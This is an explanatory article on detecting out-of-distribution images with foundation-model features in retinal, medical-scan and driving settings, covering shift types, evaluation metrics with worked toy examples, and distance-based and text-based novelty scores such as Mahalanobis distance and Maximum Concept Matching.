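# Foundation-model features for out-of-distribution detection in medical and driving images

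## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what makes a shift near or far?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning system was trained on. Images from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. An image classifier assigns one of its classes to every image, often with high confidence even when none fits. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and flags such images so that a person or a fallback system can handle them. Since 2023, many researchers have built these detectors on foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large, broad datasets and reused for many tasks.

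Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of the retina into healthy eyes and eyes with diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels. If it receives a photograph of an eye with glaucoma, taken with the usual camera, the image looks much like any other, but neither of the classifier's two answers is right. If another clinic sends an image of diabetic retinopathy from an ultra-wide-field camera, which captures a much larger part of the retina in one shot, one of the answers is right, though the classifier may not choose it. Someone might also upload a holiday photograph by mistake. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a similar test in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*. Healthy and retinopathy images are in-distribution (ID). The out-of-distribution images are images of glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration,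 204 ultra-wide-field images, and 300 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled everyday photographs.

In driving, the reference data might be Cityscapes, a set of street scenes recorded mostly in German cities. A vision system trained on Cityscapes may later have to process images that differ from it in several ways. In fog, the road, cars and pedestrians are all familiar, and only their appearance has changed. A crate that has fallen off a lorry is an unfamiliar object on an ordinary street. In India, the vehicles, streets and weather all differ at once. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested all three situations, using Cityscapes images with synthetic fog, real obstacles from the Lost and Found dataset, and scenes from the Indian Driving Dataset.

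### Scores, thresholds and grades

A detector gives each image x a novelty score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for everyday photographs, write the rule as follows:

G(x) = 1 (OOD) if S(x) ≥ λ, and G(x) = 0 (ID) if S(x) < λ.

The score may be a distance between image features or a comparison of the image with written class names. Some papers reverse the score, without affecting the results, so that a high number means the image is familiar. The threshold matters a good deal, and the two usual metrics treat it differently. Ten invented scores from the eye clinic show how.

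| Image | Status | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy retina A | ID | 0.05 |
| Healthy retina B | ID | 0.10 |
| Retinopathy A | ID | 0.15 |
| Retinopathy B | ID | 0.20 |
| Retinopathy C, slightly blurred | ID | 0.55 |
| Glaucoma A | OOD | 0.25 |
| Glaucoma B | OOD | 0.40 |
| Glaucoma C | OOD | 0.60 |
| Holiday photograph A | OOD | 0.80 |
| Holiday photograph B | OOD | 0.90 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a random OOD image scores as more novel than a random ID image, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Glaucoma A and glaucoma B each score higher than four of the five ID images but lower than the blurred one. The other three OOD images score higher than all five. So 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 23 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 92%.

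FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. Accepting four of the five ID images would be only 80%, so the threshold has to rise just above 0.55 to include the blurred one. Glaucoma A and glaucoma B then pass as normal too, which makes FPR95 2/5, or 40%. Without the blurred image, AUROC would rise from 92% to 100% and FPR95 would fall from 40% to zero. FPR95 can therefore depend heavily on a few high-scoring ID images.

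The mix of OOD images matters at least as much. Against the holiday photographs alone, this detector has an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of zero. Against the glaucoma images alone, its AUROC is 13/15, or 87%, and it misses two out of three. A single figure for the whole list doesn't show that the detector catches mistaken uploads but misses most of the glaucoma images.

Papers differ in which class they call "positive" when computing FPR95. Keser and colleagues use ID images, as above, while Zhang and colleagues use OOD images. Read literally, the second definition makes FPR95 the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones, which for the toy list is 20% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under both definitions. Below, FPR95 means the share of OOD images accepted as normal.

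### What changed: the content or the look

Glaucoma and the crate are semantic shifts, in which the image shows something that the reference data do not contain. The ultra-wide-field image and the fog are covariate shifts, in which the image looks different but the labels stay valid. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, describes semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, P(Y), caused by new classes. It describes covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), with no new classes.

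Researchers agree that a detector should flag semantic shift, but they disagree about covariate shift. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) pointed out in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that some benchmarks left out images with covariate shift and others treated them as OOD, although the point of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training set. They proposed full-spectrum detection, in which a detector should reject new classes but accept known classes whose appearance has changed. Zhang and colleagues follow this approach and count a blurry picture of a dog as ID because it still shows a dog. Keser and colleagues, however, want their monitor to flag fog.

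*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made of 14 medical datasets, also expects detectors to distinguish covariate-shifted images from ordinary ID ones. Medical training data are scarce and privacy rules restrict access to much of them, so a classifier may never learn to handle a new scanner, and in that case a warning is more useful than hoping the classifier generalises. That seems right for a clinic with a brittle classifier and wrong for one whose classifier copes well. It also makes results hard to compare across benchmarks, because flagging every foggy image counts as correct detection in some and as false alarms in others.

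Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, so they proposed that, roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all its probability lies where the reference distribution has practically none. These distributions are over pairs of image and label. A car is OOD for an animal classifier because the pair "this picture, car" has no probability in the reference data. The detector, however, sees only the picture. A glaucoma photograph paired with its true label has no probability under the retinopathy data, but its pixels alone may look ordinary, which is a large part of why such cases are hard. The definition also seems too broad. Clear-weather data put almost no probability on images of dense fog, so fog should count as OOD, yet Zhang and colleagues classify covariate-shifted images as ID. The definition therefore doesn't settle what counts as OOD, which in practice depends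 on the list of classes.

### How far it changed

"Near" and "far" describe the size of a departure, whereas "semantic" and "covariate" describe its kind. The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Near (small departure) | Far (large departure) |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic shift** | Glaucoma sent to a retinopathy classifier; a crate on a familiar street | A holiday photograph sent to the same classifier |
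| **Covariate shift** | Thin fog; a different scanner of the same type | Dense fog; a CT scan sent to a model that learned from MRI |

The holiday photograph differs in appearance as well as content, as images with large semantic shifts nearly always do. This may be why many authors combine the two axes into one. In *COOkeD*, near-OOD data differ from the ID data only in semantics, while far-OOD data also have a strong covariate shift. Yang and colleagues likewise describe near and far OOD as two levels of covariate shift on top of new content. This works tolerably for everyday photographs, but it doesn't cover an image that looks very different and still shows what the classifier learned to recognise.

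Zhang and colleagues separate near from far in two ways within one benchmark. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane and bird, they sort by content, so other pictures of objects are near, while digits, textures and scenery are far. Nearness of meaning is hard to define for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so there they call a dataset near if existing detectors did poorly on it. This is a sensible way to sort test sets by difficulty, but it makes "detectors do worse on near-OOD" true by construction for ImageNet, so that result is little evidence of whether small changes of content are inherently hard to detect.

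The semantic–covariate split is even harder to apply in medicine. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) object to it in their survey, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, using two examples. A classifier trained on chest X-rays to tell lung opacity from pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) is given a low-contrast X-ray of lung opacity and a CT slice of lung opacity. Both are covariate shifts by the usual definition, because lung opacity is one of the classes the classifier was trained on. Yet the classifier may well get the X-ray right, while its answer to the CT slice is meaningless.

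Hong and colleagues address this problem by adding a third category, *contextual* shift. They sort seven factors that can change in a clinic into the three categories. A change of imaging modality (such as X-ray, CT or MRI) or body area is a contextual shift. A new disease or other target is a semantic shift. A change in any of the other four factors (imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and preprocessing, and patient group) is a covariate shift. Hong and colleagues would reject images with a contextual shift outright, since the shift usually comes from an input error or an attack. They would send images of a new disease to a physician for labelling, and the model can later learn from them.

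Gutbrod and colleagues considered this scheme but kept the older one, amending it to count a contextual change as near-OOD if it is large enough that one would expect the classifier to become unreliable. In their brain benchmark, the classifier separates cognitively normal people from people with Alzheimer's disease on T1-weighted MRI scans, one of the standard MRI settings. Scans from a different MRI machine count as covariate-shifted ID, and so do T2-weighted scans, which use another setting and look quite different. CT scans of the same people count as near-OOD, even though the diagnoses have not changed. They explain that CT shows calcium deposits better and brain shrinkage worse, and both matter for the diagnosis. MRI scans with strokes or large tumours are also near-OOD, while MRI scans of the heart and abdomen are far-OOD.

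So a CT scan sent to a model that learned from another kind of image has no agreed place:

| Work | Reference images | How it files the CT scan |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Chest X-ray | Contextual shift |
| Ju and colleagues | Chest X-ray | Covariate shift |
| Yang and colleagues | Chest X-ray | Near-OOD |
| Gutbrod and colleagues | Brain MRI | Near-OOD |

The meaning of "far" varies just as much. Ju and colleagues use it for ImageNet photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues consider natural images of limited relevance to a medical test and take their far sets from other medical fields, whose images are presumably harder to distinguish from the ID data. According to *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024), some researchers have dropped the two categories and treat semantic shift as continuous, splitting test sets by degree. This is probably more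 accurate, but most published results still use the near and far labels, so a near-OOD score is hard to interpret without knowing which images were tested.

### The encoders

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector, called the image's features or embedding. The detectors considered here mostly use a frozen encoder, whose pretrained weights stay fixed. The encoder's training data and objective determine what it can represent.

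*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million images paired with captions from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. This places images and texts in one vector space. To classify an image, CLIP encodes the class names and picks the name whose vector is closest to the image's, so it needs no training images for those classes. Models of this type are called vision-language models (VLMs).

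The DINO family uses no text. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained DINO on ImageNet pictures without their labels. A student network receives one crop of an image and learns to reproduce a teacher network's output for another crop. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. A small DINO model classified 78.3% of ImageNet test pictures correctly just by looking up the nearest stored features. The features of pictures of the same kind evidently lie close together, which is what a distance-based detector needs.

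In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) scaled this up to 142 million images and added a second objective, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for patches of the image that it cannot see. They chose most of the images automatically from the web for their similarity to existing datasets. The training set includes one million images chosen for their resemblance to Cityscapes, another million for their resemblance to the driving dataset KITTI, and 1.4 million street scenes taken directly from the Mapillary collection. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) infers from the same selection process that the set probably held few or no medical images.

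In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled up further, training on 1.689 billion images selected from public Instagram posts and on other datasets, including Mapillary. Their largest model has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.1 billion for DINOv2. They found that long training improves the features of the whole image but degrades those of individual patches, which are the ones that could reveal a small object in a large scene. To counter this, they used Gram anchoring, which keeps the pattern of similarities between patches close to that of an earlier stage of training.

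Despite its name, Grounding DINO is an object detector from a different line of work. It learned from images with annotated objects and phrases to draw boxes around the things a text mentions. Keser and colleagues use only its image encoder.

The medical VLMs use CLIP's design of paired image and text encoders but are trained on medical data instead of general web images. BiomedCLIP was trained on figures and captions from biomedical articles, and UniMedCLIP on image–text pairs from several imaging modalities. The other two each cover one specialty. FLAIR was trained to match retinal photographs with written descriptions of eye disease, and QuiltNet was trained on about a million image–text pairs from histopathology, the study of tissue under the microscope.

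### Why these features might help

Pretraining on this scale makes it unclear which images should count as unfamiliar, since CLIP's training data surely included fog and holiday photographs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore redefines the task for CLIP so that an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named, whatever the pretraining data contained. For detectors that measure distances, the user's reference images define what is ID, again regardless of the pretraining data.

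Earlier detectors often took their features from the classifier they monitored. Hong and colleagues report that medical detectors using one popular distance on such features commonly do well on contextual shifts and poorly on new diseases. One plausible reason is that a network trained to separate healthy eyes from retinopathy does not need to learn the features that distinguish glaucoma. A broadly trained encoder might have learned them anyway. Keser and colleagues likewise expected features from large, diverse data to capture subtle visual distinctions that networks trained on limited datasets miss. A monitor built on such an encoder also needs no examples of the shifts it will face and no access to the inner layers of the car's vision system, and a vision-language model can in principle work from class names alone.

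There were also reasons from the start to doubt that foundation-model features would capture near shifts. Captions only approximate what is in an image, as Oquab and colleagues note about text-guided training, and few web captions mention a slightly enlarged optic cup, a sign of glaucoma. DINO's objective rewards an encoder for giving the same output for different crops and recoloured versions of a picture, which could train it to ignore the small differences that make up a near shift.

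Almost any reasonable features will separate a holiday photograph from a retinal image. Near shifts are harder to detect. The features of an eye with glaucoma must be farther from those of the reference eyes than the reference eyes' features are from one another, and a street with a crate on it must be distinguishable from the ordinary variation among streets. The usual tests with ImageNet as the ID set don't measure whether foundation models can do this because, as Miyai and colleagues note, the OOD images in those tests are far from ImageNet in meaning.

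## How does a pretrained encoder become a novelty detector?

A novelty detector converts an encoder's output vector into a single score for how unfamiliar an image is. Researchers compute this score in two main ways. The first stores the features of in-distribution images and measures how far a new image's features are from them, which works with any encoder. The second compares the image with written class names, which requires a vision-language model such as CLIP. Both usually leave the encoder frozen, so most of the design work is in the scoring formula.

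### Distance from the reference images

The first route runs the encoder once on each of n ID images, turning each image into a vector of d numbers. The detector stores these vectors, f₁ to fₙ, or a summary of them. For each new image, the same encoder produces a vector f, and the detector computes a score S(f) that is higher for less familiar images.

The simplest score is based on average cosine similarity. Keser and colleagues tried two versions on driving images:

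S(f) = −(1/n) Σᵢ cos(f, fᵢ)

S(f) = −cos(f, f̄), where f̄ is the mean of the stored vectors

They describe the first version as too slow for real-time use because it compares the new image with every stored one, but the detector can avoid those comparisons. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors scaled to unit length, so the average of n similarities equals one dot product with the average of the n scaled stored vectors, and the detector can compute that average in advance. The second version differs mainly in averaging the vectors before scaling them, which gives longer vectors more influence. Both versions therefore need very little computation, but one average can describe only one cluster. If healthy and retinopathy images form two clusters, the average falls in the gap between them, and an unfamiliar image that also falls there may look more typical than any reference image.

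Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this problem by keeping every stored vector. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all vectors to unit length and use the distance to the k-th closest one:

S(f) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = f/‖f‖ and z₍ₖ₎ is its k-th nearest stored neighbour

They chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) used the single nearest neighbour and cosine similarity. Distance and cosine similarity give the same ranking for unit vectors, because the squared distance is 2 − 2cos. The choice of k, however, affects the results. With k = 1, one corrupted image in the reference set makes every similar image look normal. With k = 50, a rare form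 of a disease will look novel if it has only 20 reference images, because its fiftieth neighbour must be an image of something else.

An exact nearest-neighbour search takes about n × d multiplications per image, where n is the number of reference images and d is the number of features per image. For 3,000 reference images and 1,024 features, that is about three million, far fewer than the encoder needs. Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images. The amount of computation becomes a concern when the detector scores each part of a street scene separately. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), which applies nearest neighbours in this way, reports that the computation depends on the number of stored features, the resolution of the feature map and the length of each vector. If every 16 × 16-pixel patch of a 1280 × 720 image has its own vector,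 one image requires 3,600 searches. The paper found that a sufficiently large subsample of the stored features worked well.

### Distance scaled by variation

Nearest neighbours treat every direction in feature space alike. The Mahalanobis distance instead divides each deviation by how much the ID data vary in that direction. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced it as a score for trained classifiers. For each class c, the detector computes the mean vector μ_c. It also computes one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary around their class means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

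S(f) = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Suppose there are only two features and one class. In the ID data, the first feature has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. Two new images each lie a distance of 1 from the mean, but in different directions.

| Deviation from the mean | Plain length | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1²/4 = 0.25 |
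| (0, 1) | 1 | 1²/0.01 = 100 |

The first image is half a standard deviation from the mean, which is ordinary, while the second is ten standard deviations away. An image would have to lie 20 units from the mean in the first direction to reach a score of 100.

This property could matter a great deal for near shifts. A new disease may move an image's features only slightly, so that the plain distance is hard to distinguish from normal variation among patients. The Mahalanobis distance can still be large if the features move in a direction in which ID images hardly vary.

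There is some evidence that real features behave like this. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) rewrote the squared distance as a sum over the principal directions of the data, Σᵢ yᵢ²/σᵢ², where yᵢ is the deviation in direction i and σᵢ² is the variance there. They then split the sum for a network trained on CIFAR-10, using pictures of house numbers as the OOD set. The nine directions with the most variance were enough to classify CIFAR-10 pictures with 94.1% accuracy, but gave an AUROC of only 88.1% for detection. The other 503 directions were nearly useless for classification, with 20.5% accuracy, but gave an AUROC of 94.1%, slightly higher than the 93.9% for all 512 together. However, house numbers are a far shift and the network was an ordinary classifier, so this doesn't show that a foundation model's low-variance directions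 contain signs of a new disease. They could equally contain signs of a new scanner, and the distance alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

Low-variance directions are also the hardest to estimate. A covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries. If there are fewer reference images than features, some directions show no variation and the matrix has no inverse. According to *Igeood* (2022), this happens often, and the usual remedy is the pseudo-inverse. That makes the calculation possible, but the detector then gives zero weight to any deviation in the directions where the reference images never varied.

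Sharing one covariance matrix among the classes makes it easier to estimate from few images. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) notes that sharing multiplies the number of usable images by the number of classes. A clinic with 400 healthy and 400 retinopathy images has too few in each class to estimate a separate matrix for 768 features. The combined 800 are just enough for a shared matrix, though its smallest variances will still be unreliable.

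The score also assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution of the same shape. The features of Sun and colleagues' classifier failed a test for normality. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29%, against 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five OOD sets, with an FPR95 as low as 6%, but much worse on the other two, where it reached 84%.

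Several variants try to fix these problems. According to *MahaVar* (2026), Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ first scales the features to unit length so that they fit the Gaussian assumption better. For data without labels, Adaloglou and colleagues describe a version that replaces the classes with clusters found by the k-means algorithm. Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted one Gaussian to all the data, and in the test above its AUROC matched that of the version with class means to two decimal places.

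Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Adaloglou and colleagues also describe, takes the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all ID images:

S(f) = min over c of [MD_c(f) − MD₀(f)]

The subtraction cancels deviations in any direction that doesn't distinguish the classes, because the variance around the class means equals the overall variance there and a deviation adds the same amount to both distances. If the second direction in the worked example were like this, the 100 would disappear. Relative distance therefore suits a new class that differs from the known ones in the directions that separate them from one another, but it may miss one that differs in some other way. With a single ID class, relative distance is zero for every image.

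### Boundaries and densities

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the reference features. It maps them into a higher-dimensional space with a function φ and finds the flat surface that separates most of them from the origin by the widest margin:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w·φ(fᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

S(f) = ρ − w·φ(f)

The vector w and the offset ρ define the surface, and ξᵢ measures how far reference image i falls on the wrong side of it. The setting ν, between 0 and 1, limits the share of reference images that may fall on the wrong side. The SVM uses a kernel function to compare f with some of the reference vectors, called support vectors, so it doesn't have to compute φ directly. The amount of computation grows with the number of support vectors.

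Keser and colleagues tried three types of kernel and three values of ν, and kept the combination with the highest average familiarity score on the reference images. This criterion requires no OOD images, but it is weak because different kernels give scores on different scales, and a boundary drawn loosely around everything would also score well.

The remaining methods estimate how densely the ID data fill each part of feature space, and treat sparse regions as novel. A Gaussian mixture adds up K Gaussian clouds, each with its own weight πₖ, mean and covariance matrix:

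p(f) = Σₖ πₖ N(f; μₖ, Σₖ), and S(f) = −log p(f)

The expectation–maximisation algorithm fits the clouds without labels. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features* points out that the score has to be the full likelihood because the clouds may differ in shape. The Mahalanobis distance omits a term for each cloud's volume, which is harmless only when all the volumes are equal.

Gaussian mixtures need a lot of data because, with 768 features, each extra Gaussian adds 296,065 parameters. Keser and colleagues chose the number of Gaussians, K, with the Akaike information criterion, 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × (log-likelihood), where lower is better. With 3,000 reference images, an extra Gaussian would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 99 per image to lower the criterion.

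A normalizing flow can represent more complicated shapes. It is a neural network g that turns the ID features into a standard Gaussian cloud and can be run backwards. The score combines how central the transformed vector is with how much g stretches the space around f:

S(f) = −log N(g(f); 0, I) − log |det J(f)|, where J is the matrix of derivatives of g

For most networks the determinant would be expensive to compute. Keser and colleagues used a design called RealNVP, in which each layer splits the vector into halves x₁ and x₂ and changes only one of them:

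y₁ = x₁, and y₂ = x₂ ⊙ exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

Small networks s and t compute the stretch and the shift, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Because x₁ passes through unchanged, the layer is easy to reverse, and the logarithm of its determinant is the sum of the entries of s(x₁). Keser and colleagues stacked two, four or six such steps and trained them for 100 or 200 passes over the data. This method keeps the encoder frozen, but it requires training and has many more settings to choose.

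Residual scores are much simpler. They keep the m directions in which the ID data vary most, as the columns of a matrix P, and measure the part of the new vector that these directions can't reproduce:

S(f) = ‖(f − μ) − PPᵀ(f − μ)‖²

If the detector in the worked example keeps only the first direction, the image at (1, 0) has a residual of 0 and the one at (0, 1) has a residual of 1. The residual ignores the retained directions, so an image 20 units away in the first direction would still score 0. Like the Mahalanobis distance, the residual emphasizes low-variance directions, but it doesn't divide by the variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi's version, a sum over the last 503 directions, does divide by it.

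| Score | What the detector stores | Approximate work per image | ID labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | One vector | d multiplications | No |
| Nearest neighbours | n vectors | n × d, for exact search | No |
| One-class SVM | The support vectors | One kernel value for each | No |
| Mahalanobis | C class means, one d × d matrix | d² + C × d | Yes, unless it uses one mean or k-means |
| Gaussian mixture | K means, K matrices | K × d² | No |
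| Normalizing flow | Several small networks | One pass through each | No |
| Subspace residual | m directions | 2 × m × d | No |

For whole images, the encoder takes up most of the running time. Keser and colleagues timed the encoders on 2048 × 1024 pixel street images with an NVIDIA A40 graphics card. CLIP's ResNet-50 processed 64 images per second, the largest DINOv2 model 35, and the larger Grounding DINO encoder 16. If that is too slow, they suggest checking only every few frames or shrinking the images. Shrinking seems risky if the monitor must detect small objects.

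### Comparing the image with class names

The second route replaces the stored images with text. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which has become the standard baseline. It works in four steps, the first three of which are CLIP's usual way of classifying an image:

1. Put each of the K class names into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog", and encode it as a text vector tₖ. This happens only once.
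2. Encode the new image as a vector v.
3. Compute the cosine similarity sₖ = cos(v, tₖ) for each class.
4. Turn the similarities into numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and take the largest.

MCM(x) = maxₖ exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

A high MCM value means the image is familiar, so the novelty score is −MCM. The same calculation gives both the classification and the novelty score. The temperature τ controls how strongly softmax exaggerates differences between the similarities.

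Take a detector with two class names, "healthy retina" and "diabetic retinopathy", and three images with invented similarities.

| Image | Cosines | Largest cosine | MCM at τ = 1 | MCM at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.515 | 0.998 |
| B | 0.16, 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.515 | 0.998 |
| C | 0.30, 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.502 | 0.731 |

MCM gives images A and B the same score at both temperatures, even though B matches both class names much less closely. Each of B's similarities is 0.14 lower than A's, which multiplies every exponential by exp(−0.14/τ). This factor cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. MCM therefore depends only on the differences between similarities.

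MCM rates image C as more novel than B at either temperature, even though C might be an early case of retinopathy, which resembles both classes. The score measures how much better one class name fits the image than the others do, which is related to whether any of the names fits but isn't the same thing. An image of an unknown disease can easily resemble "diabetic retinopathy" more than "healthy retina".

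### The temperature

With two ID classes, as is common in medical tests, the temperature τ changes the MCM scores but has no effect on detection. The scores look like confident probabilities at τ = 0.01 and are barely above one half at τ = 1. The score is 1/(1 + exp(−g/τ)), where g is the gap between the two similarities, so a wider gap means a higher score at every temperature. The images therefore stay in the same order, and AUROC and FPR95 do not change.

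With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which image scores higher. Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.24, and another has 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. The first scores higher at τ = 0.01 (0.995 against 0.993), but the second scores higher at τ = 1 (0.361 against 0.347). At a low temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the best match and the runner-up. At τ = 1, cosine differences are so small that MCM is approximately (1/K)(1 + the largest similarity − the average similarity), so the score depends on how far the best match exceeds the average over all classes.

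Ming and colleagues used τ = 1 in most of their experiments, whereas CLIP's own setting for classification corresponds to about 0.01. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) calls MCM at CLIP's setting MSP, for maximum softmax probability. Two papers can therefore report different results for nearly the same method.

Ming and colleagues argue that softmax helps because CLIP's similarities for an OOD image tend to be nearly equal across the ID classes, while an ID image has one that stands out. They prove that if the similarities of OOD images are even enough, softmax at any temperature above some bound T accepts no more OOD images than the largest cosine similarity alone. They estimated T at about 0.65 for a test with 100 ImageNet classes, below the temperature of 1 that they used. But the estimate depends heavily on a threshold that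 they read as 0.011. A threshold of 0.0106, which rounds to the same number, would put T at about 1.05.

Their experiments are more convincing than this check. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, leaving out softmax raised the average FPR95 from 43% to 69%. But softmax did not help on every task. With cat and dog breeds as the ID set, leaving it out lowered FPR95 from 1.7% to 0.1%.

### Variants of the text route

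The simplest alternative, maximum logit, uses the largest similarity directly:

S(x) = −maxₖ sₖ

Energy takes all the classes into account:

S(x) = −E(x), where E(x) = τ log Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

If all similarities fall by 0.14, the largest similarity and E also fall by 0.14, while MCM does not change. At τ = 0.01, E is 0.300 for image A, 0.160 for image B and 0.303 for image C, so B is clearly the most novel by this score. The three scores are related by log MCM = (maxₖ sₖ − E)/τ, and the subtraction cancels the overall level of similarity.

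Keeping the overall level of similarity helps when a holiday photograph matches none of the disease names, but hurts when the level varies for unrelated reasons, such as image style or prompt wording. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* found that the largest similarity worked well after fine-tuning, especially when the ID classes were fine-grained. Diseases within one kind of scan are also fine-grained classes, so MCM's advantage on ImageNet may not carry over to them.

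#### Local matching

CLIP's image vector mixes everything in the picture, so an unrelated object can hide a familiar one. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, addressed this by adding a local score. CLIP normally pools the features of all image regions into one vector. GL-MCM also places each region's vector vᵢ in the text space separately, applies softmax to its similarities with the class names, and takes the highest value over all regions and classes:

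L-MCM(x) = max over i and k of exp(cos(vᵢ, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ)

GL-MCM(x) = MCM(x) + w × L-MCM(x)

GL-MCM uses a CLIP model with 14 × 14 = 196 regions. The value of w is 0.5 for ImageNet, where one object usually dominates, and 1 for pictures with several objects. On ImageNet, GL-MCM lowered the average FPR95 from 43% to 35%, although the local score alone had an FPR95 of 74%.

GL-MCM is designed to accept an image if any part of it shows a known class. That suits photographs in which a person happens to stand next to the object of interest. But the method can miss a crate on a road, because one ordinary car elsewhere in the scene is enough for a high local score. Finding the crate would require looking for the least familiar region instead of the most familiar one.

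#### Negative labels

Another way to restore the information that MCM loses is to give the image somewhere else to go. The detector adds a set N of class names that are not in the ID set, applies softmax to all the names together, and adds up the share that goes to the extra ones:

S(x) = Σ over k in N of exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ over all j of exp(sⱼ/τ)

Suppose the extra name is "holiday photograph", with a similarity of 0.18 to image A and 0.25 to image B. At τ = 0.01, the novelty score is below 0.00001 for A and above 0.999 for B, whereas MCM could not separate the two images.

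The difficulty is choosing the names. According to the survey by Miyai and colleagues, the earliest method used the actual OOD class names, which nobody would have in practice. NegLabel selects words from a large collection based on their distance from the ID names. EOE prompts a large language model to suggest classes, and can request near or far ones. CLIPN instead trains a second text encoder to represent "no", using a separate set of captioned images.

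For near shifts, the useful extra name would be "glaucoma". A clinic can list known eye diseases, but this helps only with the diseases on the list, and only if the model can tell them apart.

#### Learning the prompts

If a few labelled ID images are available, CoOp can use them to learn better prompts. It replaces the words around the class name with vectors and adjusts these until the images match their correct classes, leaving both encoders frozen. The detector then computes MCM as before.

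LoCoOp also uses the parts of the training images that don't appear to show the labelled class, such as the background behind a dog. It treats them as examples of OOD content and trains the prompts not to match them. Researchers commonly use one to 16 images per class, while Ju and colleagues used 50 for their medical tests. In *GL-MCM*'s comparison on ImageNet, the average FPR95 was 43% for MCM without training, 37% for CoOp with 16 images per class, and 34% for LoCoOp with the same number.

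LoCoOp's idea may be less suited to medical images. The parts of a retinopathy photograph without visible damage look like healthy retina, which is an ID class, so treating them as OOD could train the prompts to exclude healthy retina from the ID classes.

Prompts can also be improved without training. Ming and colleagues averaged the text vectors of five differently worded prompts, which reduced FPR95 on ImageNet from 38% to 35% with a larger CLIP model. Ju and colleagues wrote hierarchical prompts that add clinical details to the class name.

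### What each route requires

Distance-based methods need in-distribution images that represent the normal variation where the detector will run, but most of their scores don't need labels. Text-based methods need class names and a model that can match those names to images. Only the few-shot versions of text-based methods need labelled images.

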